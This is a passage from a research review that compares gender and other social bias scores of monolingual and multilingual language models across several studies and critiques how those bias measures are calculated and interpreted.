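Levy and colleagues pretrained a BERT encoder on Wikipedia in each of five languages: English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. They gave every language as many articles as the Italian Wikipedia, the third largest of the five, by sampling from the larger Wikipedias and duplicating randomly chosen articles in the smaller ones. Some of the Hebrew text was therefore repeated, and the number of words may still have differed between languages.

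The researchers then fine-tuned each encoder, training it further to label text in one language as positive or negative. The monolingual and multilingual encoders for a language had the same fine-tuning data, so differences between them should come from pretraining.

To test for bias, they filled templates such as "Everyone hates [group] women" with different races, religions and nationalities, and made a matching version about men. Professional translators produced the other four languages, and a separate set of native speakers checked the results. A fair model should give a sentence the same probability of being positive whichever group it names. The measure of bias is how far these probabilities spread:

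spread = mean<sub>*j*</sub> SD<sub>*g*</sub> *p*(*j*, *g*)

Here *p*(*j*, *g*) is the probability that template *j* is positive when it names group *g*. The formula takes the standard deviation across groups for each template and averages it over all templates. If a model gave a template a probability of 0.6 for two religions and 0.8 for two others, the standard deviation for that template would be 0.1. The measure doesn't show which groups a model favours.

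The table shows the spread with monolingual pretraining before each arrow and the spread with multilingual pretraining after it.

| Sentences | English | Spanish | Italian | Chinese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, women | 0.079 → 0.063 | 0.090 → 0.065 | 0.121 → 0.131 | 0.050 → 0.034 | 0.071 → 0.081 |
| Race, men | 0.068 → 0.058 | 0.092 → 0.059 | 0.100 → 0.147 | 0.051 → 0.027 | 0.077 → 0.103 |
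| Religion, women | 0.112 → 0.099 | 0.071 → 0.071 | 0.100 → 0.104 | 0.063 → 0.122 | 0.172 → 0.136 |
| Religion, men | 0.104 → 0.090 | 0.078 → 0.081 | 0.085 → 0.096 | 0.061 → 0.121 | 0.167 → 0.125 |
| Nationality, women | 0.014 → 0.019 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.023 → 0.049 | 0.035 → 0.024 | 0.064 → 0.084 |
| Nationality, men | 0.018 → 0.013 | 0.026 → 0.024 | 0.029 → 0.065 | 0.038 → 0.024 | 0.080 → 0.090 |

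The spread fell in 15 of the 30 comparisons, rose in 14 and stayed the same in one. The direction seems to depend on the language. The multilingual encoder had the larger spread in every Italian comparison, but the smaller spread in five of the six English ones. Levy and colleagues averaged over three fine-tuning runs but apparently pretrained each encoder only once, so the Italian pattern could be due to chance variation in a single pretraining run.

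Levy and colleagues also don't state which of their two multilingual encoders these figures describe. This matters because one was trained on five times as much text in each language as the other.

Accuracy did change fairly consistently. With the reduced text, the multilingual encoder labelled the test sentences less accurately than the monolingual one in 19 of 20 combinations of language and topic. With all the text, it was still less accurate in 15 of the 20, despite having as much text in each language as the monolingual encoder. English was the exception, with small gains on all four topics. On the gender sentences, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 98.1% in English but fell from 71.3% to 57.4% in Hebrew. An encoder that can't distinguish positive from negative sentences may have a small spread for that reason alone.

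### What the experiment found about gender

The table above has no row for gender because Levy and colleagues did not publish one. They had 54 test sentences about gender alone, arranged in 27 pairs whose sentences differed only in whether they described women or men. They ran these through the released multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-R, after fine-tuning, and found no significant difference between women and men.

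Levy and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small. With 27 pairs, a simple sign test would be significant only if at least 20 differed in the same direction, so it would detect only a strong, consistent bias. When the sentences also named a race, religion or nationality, which gave many more pairs, predictions for women and men differed significantly in many languages.

All these gender results come from released multilingual encoders, so the best-matched experiment on encoders provides no evidence about whether monolingual or multilingual pretraining produces more gender bias.

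### Fine-tuning on one language or five

Levy and colleagues also kept the pretraining fixed and varied only the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the released mBERT on sentiment data in either one language or all five together. Each arrow goes from the spread with monolingual fine-tuning to the spread with multilingual fine-tuning.

| Sentences | English | Spanish | Italian | Chinese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
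| Race, women | 0.045 → 0.036 | 0.078 → 0.127 | 0.110 → 0.077 | 0.089 → 0.107 | 0.096 → 0.135 |
| Race, men | 0.058 → 0.048 | 0.062 → 0.069 | 0.075 → 0.069 | 0.084 → 0.098 | 0.104 → 0.162 |
| Religion, women | 0.059 → 0.078 | 0.053 → 0.058 | 0.092 → 0.100 | 0.052 → 0.104 | 0.161 → 0.246 |
| Religion, men | 0.063 → 0.096 | 0.056 → 0.070 | 0.087 → 0.099 | 0.056 → 0.101 | 0.167 → 0.217 |
| Nationality, women | 0.030 → 0.052 | 0.070 → 0.121 | 0.054 → 0.122 | 0.041 → 0.089 | 0.078 → 0.202 |
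| Nationality, men | 0.043 → 0.054 | 0.081 → 0.123 | 0.070 → 0.087 | 0.042 → 0.082 | 0.087 → 0.154 |

The pattern is much clearer here, with the spread rising in 26 of the 30 comparisons and falling only for race in English and Italian. Fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on several languages at once may therefore increase its bias, regardless of how pretraining affected it.

The other languages may not be the only cause, because multilingual fine-tuning also mixed different kinds of text. The English, Spanish and Chinese data were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew data were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian data were tweets and hotel reviews. When Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the three sets of Amazon reviews, multilingual fine-tuning changed the predicted sentiment less. They did not report results for gender in this experiment either.

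### Six generative models

Nie and colleagues published gender scores. They trained monolingual models of English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, each with 2.6 billion parameters, and one multilingual model of all five languages. Each model trained on about 52 billion tokens (a table of training settings in the paper lists 57 billion), mostly from web pages. The multilingual model's training text combined a 20% sample of each monolingual collection.

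These generative models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so their CrowS-Pairs scores aren't directly comparable with those of encoders such as BERT, which also use the tokens after it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model favoured the stereotype.

| Language | Monolingual, all pairs | Multilingual, all pairs | Monolingual, gender | Multilingual, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
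| English | 60.9 | 48.4 | 64.1 | 46.2 |
| German | 58.6 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 53.8 |
| French | 60.6 | 48.3 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| Spanish | 63.5 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Italian | 57.8 | 42.9 | 57.2 | 47.8 |

On gender, the multilingual model scored closer to 50 than the monolingual model in every language. The percentages are consistent with a set of 320 gender pairs, on which a neutral model would score between about 44.5 and 55.5. Only the multilingual model scored within that range, and it did so in all five languages.

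The English, French and Italian gaps would be statistically significant even if the two models disagreed on half the pairs. The German and Spanish gaps, of 22 and 21 pairs, would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 39% and 36% of the pairs, respectively. All five gaps go in the same direction, so the gender result looks fairly solid for these models. But the five comparisons aren't independent, because they share one multilingual model, and a second training run might give different scores.

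The scores for all pairs are less convincing. In Italian, the multilingual and monolingual models were about equally far from neutral, at 7.1 and 7.8 points, but in opposite directions. The multilingual model favoured the stereotype in only 33.9% of the Italian pairs about race, while the monolingual model was almost exactly neutral at 50.4%.

Some of the averages near 50 also hide strong preferences. The multilingual model scored 48.3 overall in French, but 87.1 on sexual orientation and 33.3 on nationality. The French monolingual model scored slightly lower on sexual orientation, at 84.9. Kumar found a similar pattern when comparing English tests with translated ones. Average scores were closer to neutral in the other languages, but the scores of individual items were just as far from neutral as in English.

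Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their translated pairs may miss stereotypes specific to other countries, which could hide a difference between monolingual and multilingual models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the German BERT and the multilingual one had similar scores on a translated test, but the German BERT was much more biased on a test based on a survey of the German community.

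### Questions with and without an answer

Nie and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. A passage might mention a boy and a girl, and the question might ask which of them is bad at maths. The ambiguous version of the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a detail that makes one of the two people the correct answer. Each question has three options, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

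The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over nine kinds of bias.

| Language | Ambiguous, monolingual | Ambiguous, multilingual | Definite answer, monolingual | Definite answer, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3 | 25.0 | 48.7 | 43.4 |
| German | 4.4 | 27.9 | 49.3 | 40.7 |
| French | 6.0 | 28.5 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Spanish | 6.2 | 21.6 | 47.3 | 43.4 |
| Italian | 5.5 | 23.8 | 47.5 | 43.7 |

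The multilingual model did much better on ambiguous questions and somewhat worse on those with a definite answer. Nie and colleagues suggest that training on several languages makes a model more cautious, so it chooses "unknown" more often on both kinds of question. They count this as less bias because a model that chooses "unknown" isn't relying on a stereotype.

A simpler explanation is that none of the models was very good at reading comprehension. A model that always picked one of the two people at random would score 0% on the ambiguous questions and 50% on the others, close to the monolingual models' scores. The multilingual model still scored below the guessing rate on ambiguous questions. The scoring method may also have favoured short answers, because it summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without adjusting for length.

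The monolingual and multilingual models barely differed on gender. The monolingual models chose "unknown" for 0% to 1.0% of ambiguous gender questions, and the multilingual model for 0.4% to 2.9%. On gender questions with a definite answer, the monolingual models were right 45.6% to 52.4% of the time, and the multilingual model 47.2% to 50.3%.

BBQ has its own bias score, which ignores "unknown" answers and measures how often the remaining ones follow the stereotype:

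bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score runs from −100%, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every one follows it. The table gives the gender scores and the average distance from zero across all nine kinds of bias.

| Language | Gender, monolingual | Gender, multilingual | Average distance, monolingual | Average distance, multilingual |
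|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −11.3 | −1.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| German | −0.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| French | −1.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | −0.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Italian | −6.8 | −4.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

On gender, the multilingual model's score was closer to zero than the monolingual models' scores in English, Spanish and Italian, but further from zero in German and French. Across all nine kinds of bias, it was closer in two languages, further in two and equal in Italian. These figures don't support Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the multilingual model was less biased in every language on both tests. For BBQ, that conclusion depends on treating "unknown" answers as the measure of bias.

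### Reading comprehension and a fifth of the text

To check their models' general ability, Nie and colleagues used Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four options per question. Guessing would give 25%.

| Language | Monolingual | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| German | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| French | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Spanish | 35.2 | 27.8 |
| Italian | 33.3 | 27.2 |

The monolingual models did somewhat better than guessing, and the multilingual model did only slightly better than guessing. According to the paper's abstract, the multilingual model was more accurate, but that is true only on BBQ, where it gained accuracy by choosing "unknown" more often.

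Nie and colleagues attribute the low comprehension scores to the amount of training text. The multilingual model had about 10 billion tokens in each language, while each monolingual model had 52 billion. The same difference could explain the bias scores, since a model that handles a language poorly may also not learn its stereotypes. Nie and colleagues didn't train a monolingual model on only 10 billion tokens, which would have helped separate the effect of less text from the effect of more languages.

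Their result therefore applies to a developer who splits a fixed amount of training across several languages. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer keeps all of a low-resource language's text and adds text in other languages.

### A mistaken citation

The two experiments can seem to agree because Nie and colleagues cite the earlier one, by Levy and colleagues, in support of their own. In both the preprint and the published version, they credit it with evidence that multilingual pretraining typically reduces bias.

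Levy and colleagues conclude in both the preprint and the conference version of their study that multilingual pretraining has no consistent effect on bias compared with monolingual pretraining. Both versions contain the same 30 comparisons. The mistaken claim that they found a reduction in bias may come from their abstract, which makes a different comparison and reports more bias after multilingual fine-tuning than after multilingual pretraining.

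The two studies disagree, but they could both be right because they tested different models on different tasks. Levy and colleagues tested encoders on sentiment and reported results for race, religion and nationality. The other study tested much larger generative models on stereotypes and also reported results for gender. For choosing an encoder, Levy and colleagues probably provide the better evidence on the effect of pretraining in general, but they have no matched result for gender.

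### Matched experiments since 2025

No matched experiment on bias in a truly low-resource language seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have trained suitable sets of models but used them to study other things.

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained small bilingual models, controlling the amount of text in each language and the order of the training data. They tested whether a grammatical structure in one language makes a model more likely to use the same structure in another. The effect was less reliable between less similar languages and could depend on which language came first in the test. If stereotypes transfer between languages in the same way, results from English and German may not hold for a language with no close relatives in the training data.

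*BabyBabelLM* (2025) comes closer to covering small languages, with monolingual, bilingual and multilingual models trained on modest amounts of text of the kind children might encounter. The monolingual models were generally better at grammar than the multilingual one, except in four of the languages with the least text. Researchers could test these models for bias without training new ones, but the results might be hard to interpret because both the monolingual and the multilingual models were close to guessing on Belebele.

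*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) is the closest to a matched bias test in a small language. It compares Llama 2, a generative model trained mainly on English, with an early version of Latxa, which is Llama 2 with further training on Basque, so the two share an architecture and starting point. The researchers expected Latxa to link jobs with gender less strongly, because Basque has no grammatical gender. But Latxa often suggested "waitress" or "cleaner" for women and "manager" or "engineer" for men, while Llama 2's suggestions were more balanced. When the researchers named the United States as the country, Llama 2's scores for uneven treatment were up to four times lower.

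Latxa had more total training than Llama 2, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Basque from the effect of extra training. The researchers also apparently didn't prompt the models in Basque, the language Latxa was built for, so the result may not apply to it.

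## Why multilingual models might score lower

Multilingual models often score closer to neutral than monolingual ones on CrowS-Pairs, though not in every language or on every test. They may have weaker stereotypes because text in other languages dilutes those in any one language. They may also handle a low-resource language too poorly to reproduce its stereotypes, or blend the associations of several languages, which could lower or raise a score. Finally, the tests may mismeasure multilingual models because these models split words into more fragments and arrange their vectors differently.

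Several of these explanations could be true at once, but it matters which has the most effect. If a model scores 52 because it has learned very little Maltese, better Maltese training may make it more biased. There is less reason to expect this if the low score comes from other languages weakening the model's stereotypes.

### Dilution by other languages

Suppose Dutch text links a job with women and Turkish text links it with men. Training one encoder on both languages pushes some of its shared weights in opposite directions, so it may learn only a weak association in each language. But if text in every language links the job with women, the languages reinforce each other and the association should survive.

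If training on several languages dilutes the stereotypes found in any one of them, stereotypes specific to one language should fade more than widespread ones. Scores should also move towards neutral but not past it, unless the data in the other languages contains the opposite stereotype.

The evidence for dilution is weak. In Ahn and Oh's tests, mBERT had less ethnic bias than the monolingual encoders in English, German and Spanish, but not in the other languages. In French, mBERT scored higher on stereotypes contributed by French volunteers than on translated American ones. Dilution predicts the opposite pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

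*How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023) tested models on StereoSet, an English set of stereotypes, and its translations into German, French, Spanish and Turkish. Monolingual English models had the strongest bias, and Turkish models had the weakest. This may only mean that English stereotypes are most common in English text. The multilingual generative model mGPT-2 partly preferred the opposite of the stereotypes, which dilution alone can't easily explain.

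### Harmless preferences fade too

Associations that almost everyone shares are a better test of dilution. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño tested two, the preference for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons, by running WEAT on 16 kinds of word vectors in nine languages. If dilution were the only cause of lower scores, these preferences should be as strong in multilingual models as in monolingual ones.

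Translated word lists can spoil such a test. In Spanish, "fiddle" and "violin" both become *violín*, and *hoja*, the translation of "blade", also means a sheet of paper. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño therefore collected 82 sets of lists from native speakers, who listed flowers, insects and other things familiar in their own culture.

They also trained their own models, which give each word one fixed vector, using about 1.8 billion words in each language. They trained one version on a single language, another on that language and English, and a third on all nine languages. Each language had the same amount of text in every version, so a shortage of text can't explain a weaker association in the multilingual ones.

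The table shows the median effect size for flowers and insects in six of the languages. A positive number means that flowers are closer to pleasant words. The results for BERT, mBERT and XLM-R use vectors from the input layer, which do not yet reflect context.

| Vectors | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one language | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
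| Fixed, with English | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fixed, nine languages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Monolingual BERT | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| mBERT | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| XLM-R | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

mBERT had a lower effect than the monolingual BERT in every language but Italian, and in English, Arabic and Turkish its median was negative, which puts insects closer to pleasant words. Among the fixed vectors, training on nine languages weakened the preference in English, Spanish, Italian and Turkish but not in German or Arabic.

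These figures are uncertain. German and Italian each had 24 sets of word lists, but Turkish had only two and Arabic had one. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that the weakening in their own jointly trained models was not statistically significant. The weakening also depended on the word lists. With the original American lists, the English effect was 1.3 whether the vectors were trained on one language or nine, but with the five newer English sets it fell from 0.9 with one language to 0.1 with nine.

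Even so, the results suggest that dilution isn't the whole explanation. Something seems to weaken associations in multilingual models even when text in every language should support them. If it weakens gender associations too, a low gender score doesn't show that a model has learned fewer stereotypes than other associations. Researchers could check this by running a test of harmless associations alongside the gender test. If both effects are near zero, the gender result is weak evidence of fairness.

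España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño tested two possible causes. One was word frequency, since an imbalance between pleasant and unpleasant words in the training text might create an artificial preference. This imbalance seemed to explain about half the variation in the flower test when they used only the original and translated lists, one per language, but it explained almost none after they added the 82 native sets.

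The other possible explanation was the shape of the vector space. If two languages' vectors have the same shape, one set can be rotated onto the other without changing the distances between words. Forcing differently shaped sets into a common space may distort meanings. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño measured how far each language's space departed from the English one. Effects tended to be smaller where the departure was larger, but this explained only about 10% of the variation. In a later talk, *Human Biases in Multilingual Models*, España-Bonet (2023) still left the cause open.

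### Weak competence

A model that handles a language poorly may miss both its stereotypes and its harmless associations. Suppose it responds to the stereotype in a share *c* of the CrowS-Pairs sentences. In those pairs it prefers the stereotyped sentence 60% of the time, and in the rest it guesses. Its score is then

60*c* + 50(1 − *c*) = 50 + 10*c*

| Share of pairs the model responds to (*c*) | Score | Expected stereotyped choices in 262 pairs |
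|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 55.0 | 144 |
| 0.25 | 52.5 | 138 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 131 |

The first three models have the same underlying preference, but their scores range from 52.5 to 60. The score alone can't distinguish the third model from one that understands every pair and prefers the stereotype in 52.5% of them. With 262 pairs, it can't even distinguish the third model from a neutral one. That would take at least about 1,500 pairs.

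If weak competence explains the lower scores, bias should increase as a model gets better at a language, which dilution doesn't predict. The best evidence for the competence explanation comes from generative models. *EuroGEST* tested 24 of them in English and 29 other European languages, including Maltese and Irish, on 16 stereotypes such as "women are empathetic" and "men are leaders".

Each test item has a masculine and a feminine version. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Where the sentence itself doesn't show gender, the researchers add "he said" or "she said", or "the man said" or "the woman said". They then calculate the masculine share of the probability:

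*r* = *P*<sub>masc</sub> / (*P*<sub>masc</sub> + *P*<sub>fem</sub>)

Here *P* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The stereotype rate is the average *r* for stereotypes about men divided by the average *r* for stereotypes about women. For example, averages of 0.63 and 0.56 give a rate of 1.125. A model that prefers masculine forms regardless of what the sentence is about would have equal averages and a rate of 1, which counts as no stereotyping.

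The rate rose with model size in every model family. In Qwen 2.5, 13 of the 16 stereotypes became stronger as size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three, that women are weak, that men are providers, and that men are sexual, were slight or reversed in most languages. Models also generally had higher rates in languages that their developers officially support. Training models to follow instructions did not consistently lower the rate.

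This is what we would expect if weak competence explained the lower scores, and the researchers suggest that more capable models are better at picking up such patterns. But larger models may also be better at carrying associations from one language to another. All the models were multilingual, so the comparison doesn't show whether a monolingual model of equal competence would be more biased.

The matched experiments give mixed support. Nie and colleagues' multilingual model, which scored closer to neutral on gender, did barely better than chance on reading comprehension. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, however, multilingual encoders were usually less accurate than monolingual ones but not consistently less biased.

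### Filipino and the amount of training text

Gamboa and Lee (2024) argue in *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models* that models learn more bias in a language when they see more text in it. They adapted 204 CrowS-Pairs items about gender and sexual orientation. The Filipino pronoun *siya* means both "he" and "she", so they replaced the first pronoun in a sentence with *ang babae* ("the woman") or *ang lalaki* ("the man").

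They also adapted WinoQueer, a test of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, into 6,870 sentence pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the more biased sentence.

| Model | Gender (131 pairs) | Sexual orientation (73 pairs) | WinoQueer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 57.3 | 54.8 | 38.9 |
| XLM-R | 47.3 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa-Tagalog | 53.4 | 74.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-2 | 53.4 | 68.5 | 51.7 |
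| SEA-LION 3B | 74.8 | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| SEA-LION 7B | 63.4 | 64.4 | 70.4 |

RoBERTa-Tagalog is an encoder trained only on Filipino. The SEA-LION models are generative models for Southeast Asian languages, and were trained on the most Filipino text of the multilingual models whose training data Gamboa and Lee could check. RoBERTa-Tagalog and the SEA-LION models all scored well above 50 overall, which supports the argument.

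The evidence that multilingual encoders score lower is much weaker for gender. On 131 pairs, a neutral model would score between about 41 and 59, and all three encoders are within that range. mBERT chose the biased sentence in five more pairs than RoBERTa-Tagalog did. The difference between the Filipino encoder and the multilingual ones comes from the sexual-orientation items, where RoBERTa-Tagalog chose the biased sentence in 54 of 73 pairs, compared with 40 for mBERT and 36 for XLM-R.

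GPT-2 doesn't fit the argument well either. Its training text was almost entirely English, yet it scored the same as RoBERTa-Tagalog on the gender pairs. It may have learned enough Filipino incidentally, or the scores may partly reflect something other than Filipino stereotypes.

Neither Gamboa and Lee nor the EuroGEST researchers compared bias with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring both for the same model and language would test the competence explanation more directly than comparing bias with model size or the amount of training text.

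### Associations carried between languages

In a multilingual encoder, the vector for a Maltese job title may lie close to the vectors for its English and Italian translations. Associations learned from English text can then affect the Maltese word. This lowers the Maltese bias score if the English stereotype is weaker than the local one or runs the other way, and raises it if the English stereotype is stronger.

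If this is the main process, a multilingual encoder's biases in a small language should resemble those in English more closely than a monolingual encoder's do. The resemblance should be greatest for related languages and borrowed words. *I play of the cello (2026)*, a study of how constructions spread between languages in multilingual models, summarises earlier evidence that similar languages are more likely to share representations and that these shared representations may lean towards English.

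Spanish grammar provides an example. Speakers often leave out subject pronouns, so *Habita en Perú* can mean "He lives in Peru", "She lives in Peru" or "You live in Peru". In *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022) took 283 Spanish sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without one from a collection of natural text. For each encoder, they divided the average score of the main verb in the first group by the average in the second. This ratio was significantly higher for mBERT than for the Spanish encoder BETO, so mBERT favoured the English pattern of including the pronoun more than BETO did.

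mBERT showed a similar lean in Greek, where the subject can come before or after the verb. It favoured the English order, with the subject first, more than GreekBERT did. The Spanish result could matter for gender, because a sentence with *él* or *ella* states a gender that Spanish speakers often leave unstated. But the experiment didn't measure stereotypes.

English may have influenced these encoders through their training text rather than through shared vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that Wikipedia articles in other languages are often translations from English, so mBERT could have learned English-like sentences directly from its Spanish and Greek text. A monolingual encoder trained on the same articles might show the same influence. This is a particular concern for small languages if translations make up much of the available text.

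Languages in a multilingual model seem to partly share gender information. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found that classifiers trained to detect gender in one language's vectors work well on other languages, but removing the gender information found in one language did not efficiently remove it from another. Languages apparently have several similar gender directions and also much gender information of their own, so English associations could reach other languages without replacing the local ones.

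Some of the Filipino results suggest that stereotypes can pass from English into Filipino. *Tomboy* and *lesbiyana*, two Filipino words for queer women and trans men, come from English, while *bakla* and *bading*, used for gay men and trans women among others, do not. XLM-R preferred the biased sentence in 78.5% of the *tomboy* pairs and 64.0% of the *lesbiyana* pairs, but in only 43.5% of the pairs for each of the other two. Gamboa and Lee suggest that models link the English-looking words with stereotypes from English text.

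GPT-2 also scored higher on *tomboy* and *lesbiyana* than on *bakla* and *bading*. But mBERT didn't show the same effect, scoring only 42.8 and 28.6 on the two borrowed words. The WinoQueer pairs also combine 140 stereotypes with a few templates and labels, so unusual results for one label can affect well over a thousand pairs. This makes the percentages less reliable than the number of pairs suggests.

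Multilingual pretraining can also make a model more biased. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) separated its effect from that of labelled English data. Multilingual pretraining changed gender bias more in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, while the labelled English data changed it more in Chinese. Overall, the large increases in bias came mainly from pretraining. These could come from stereotypes in other languages or some side effect of multilingual training.

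A simple version of the sharing explanation is that a bilingual model's associations fall halfway between those of its two languages. Lauscher and Glavaš reported a pattern like this for fixed word vectors, but España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño didn't find it. In their flower test, the effect was 1.0 for Turkish alone and 0.9 for English alone, but 0.6 for Turkish trained together with English. Averaging the two languages can't produce a value below both, so unless the difference is chance, something else must have weakened the association.

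### Absolute differences and the Thai scores

A measure can also make weak competence look like strong bias. Zhou and Lu translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai with Google Translate and tested six multilingual models. They used a new measure, the normalised bias score (NBS), to compare models with one another:

NBS = mean<sub>*k*</sub> |*PS*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>) − *PS*(*s*′<sub>*k*</sub>)| / *W*

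Here *PS* is the sum of log-probabilities that CrowS-Pairs uses, and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> and *s*′<sub>*k*</sub> are the two sentences in pair *k*. The divisor *W* is the average size of a model's sums across all five languages. For an encoder tested in five languages, this formula can't give more than 10, so Zhou and Lu must have multiplied their published scores by a constant.

The table shows their average scores for gender, nationality, race and religion together.

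| Language | mBERT | XLM-R | XGLM | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.8 | 37.1 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 50.8 | 21.7 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 11.0 |
| Russian | 49.8 | 38.3 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Indonesian | 58.9 | 50.4 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| Thai | 90.7 | 63.4 | 21.8 | 31.7 | 13.0 | 10.2 |

The formula takes the absolute difference between the two sentences, so it ignores which one the model prefers. Suppose a model favours the stereotype by 2 in one pair and the opposite by 2 in another. Its CrowS-Pairs score is 50, but its average absolute difference is 2, the same as for a model that favours the stereotype by 2 both times. Random errors also add to the total instead of cancelling out. A high NBS can therefore mean strong stereotypes, strong preferences against them or erratic predictions.

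mBERT's Thai score of 90.7 is nearly twice its English score. Zhou and Lu suggest that Thai has too little training text and that this increases bias, but poor predictions could have the same effect on the score. The measure adds up differences over all the shared tokens, and *W* is the same for every language, so a language whose sentences split into more tokens can also get a higher score. mBERT's gender score in Thai was 74.8, lower than its Thai scores for the other three kinds of bias but still higher than its gender score in any other language.

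Zhou and Lu instead attribute Qwen 2.5's low Thai score to its poor Thai. This is plausible, but their table gives it little support. Qwen scored 13.1 in Russian, which it officially supports, and 11.4 in English, so its Thai score isn't unusually low. Only its Chinese and Indonesian scores stand out.

Comparisons between encoders and generative models are even less reliable. For the generative models, Zhou and Lu calculated NBS from the raw scores a model produces before converting them to probabilities, so the two kinds of NBS are based on different quantities. Llama 3's low NBS therefore doesn't establish that it is less biased than mBERT.

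The gender results don't clearly follow grammar either. Zhou and Lu conclude that Russian has stronger gender bias because its verbs and adjectives mark gender. Russian had the highest gender score of the five languages in XGLM and Gemma 3, but the lowest in XLM-R (37.1).

### Word fragments and vector geometry

Splitting words into fragments can also affect CrowS-Pairs. Suppose one encoder treats "nurse" as a single token and another splits it into "nur" and "se". When the test hides the whole word, the first encoder has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, including "woman" or "man". When the test hides only "se", the second encoder can predict it from "nur", so the gendered word makes little difference. The two sentences then get closer scores, and small random effects are more likely to determine which score is higher.

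A multilingual encoder usually splits words in low-resource languages into more pieces than a monolingual encoder does, which could push its score towards 50 even if both have the same stereotypes. If so, masking all the pieces of a word together should narrow the gap between their scores, whereas it should make no difference if the cause is dilution.

Fragments also affect tests that compare vectors. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño built each word's vector by adding up the vectors of its fragments, without putting the word in a sentence. They suspect, but did not test, that this loses some of the word's meaning. That loss might explain why the measured preference for flowers was weaker even in monolingual BERT models than in most fixed-vector models.

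Results for a single model also vary with the method. Earlier researchers who put the words in sentences measured English BERT's preference for flowers at 0.22, 0.64 and 0.67. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used isolated words and got 0.5 at the input layer and −0.1 near the top. Only the last figure would suggest that BERT has no preference for flowers.

The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between monolingual and multilingual encoders. In the test of instruments and weapons, using native speakers' lists, the Italian effects at the input layer were 0.3 for the monolingual BERT and 0.4 for mBERT. In the next-to-last layer, they were 0.1 and 0.8. In Spanish, the monolingual BERT had the larger effect at the input layer, 0.6 to 0.3, and mBERT had the larger effect by the same margin in the next-to-last layer. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found no consistent or significant differences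 between layers, so much of this variation may be noise.

Even generative models tested on whole sentences can be affected. EuroGEST notes that masculine forms are often more common in training text and need fewer tokens, which can make them look more probable. It therefore compares stereotypes about men with stereotypes about women instead of counting how often a model prefers the masculine form.

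### The two Maltese encoders

mBERT plausibly scores low in some languages because it handles them badly, but this explanation is harder to apply to the gap between BERTu and mBERTu. These two encoders did about equally well on Maltese grammar and sentiment, yet BERTu scored 4.2 points higher on CrowS-Pairs. Their similar results on the Maltese tasks make a large difference in competence less likely, though they may still not recognise the same stereotypes.

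Word splitting is a better candidate explanation for lower scores. mBERTu has far fewer Maltese tokens in its vocabulary than BERTu, so it probably splits more Maltese words into fragments. Its pretraining on 104 other languages could also have diluted Maltese stereotypes or replaced them with foreign ones that the translated test doesn't capture.

Further tests on the same two encoders could separate these possibilities, which Galea and Borg's scores can't. Rescoring CrowS-Pairs with whole words hidden would show how much of the gap comes from word fragments. Testing harmless preferences with lists written by Maltese speakers would show whether mBERTu has weaker associations in general or only weaker stereotypes.

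## Debiasing an encoder with data in the low-resource language

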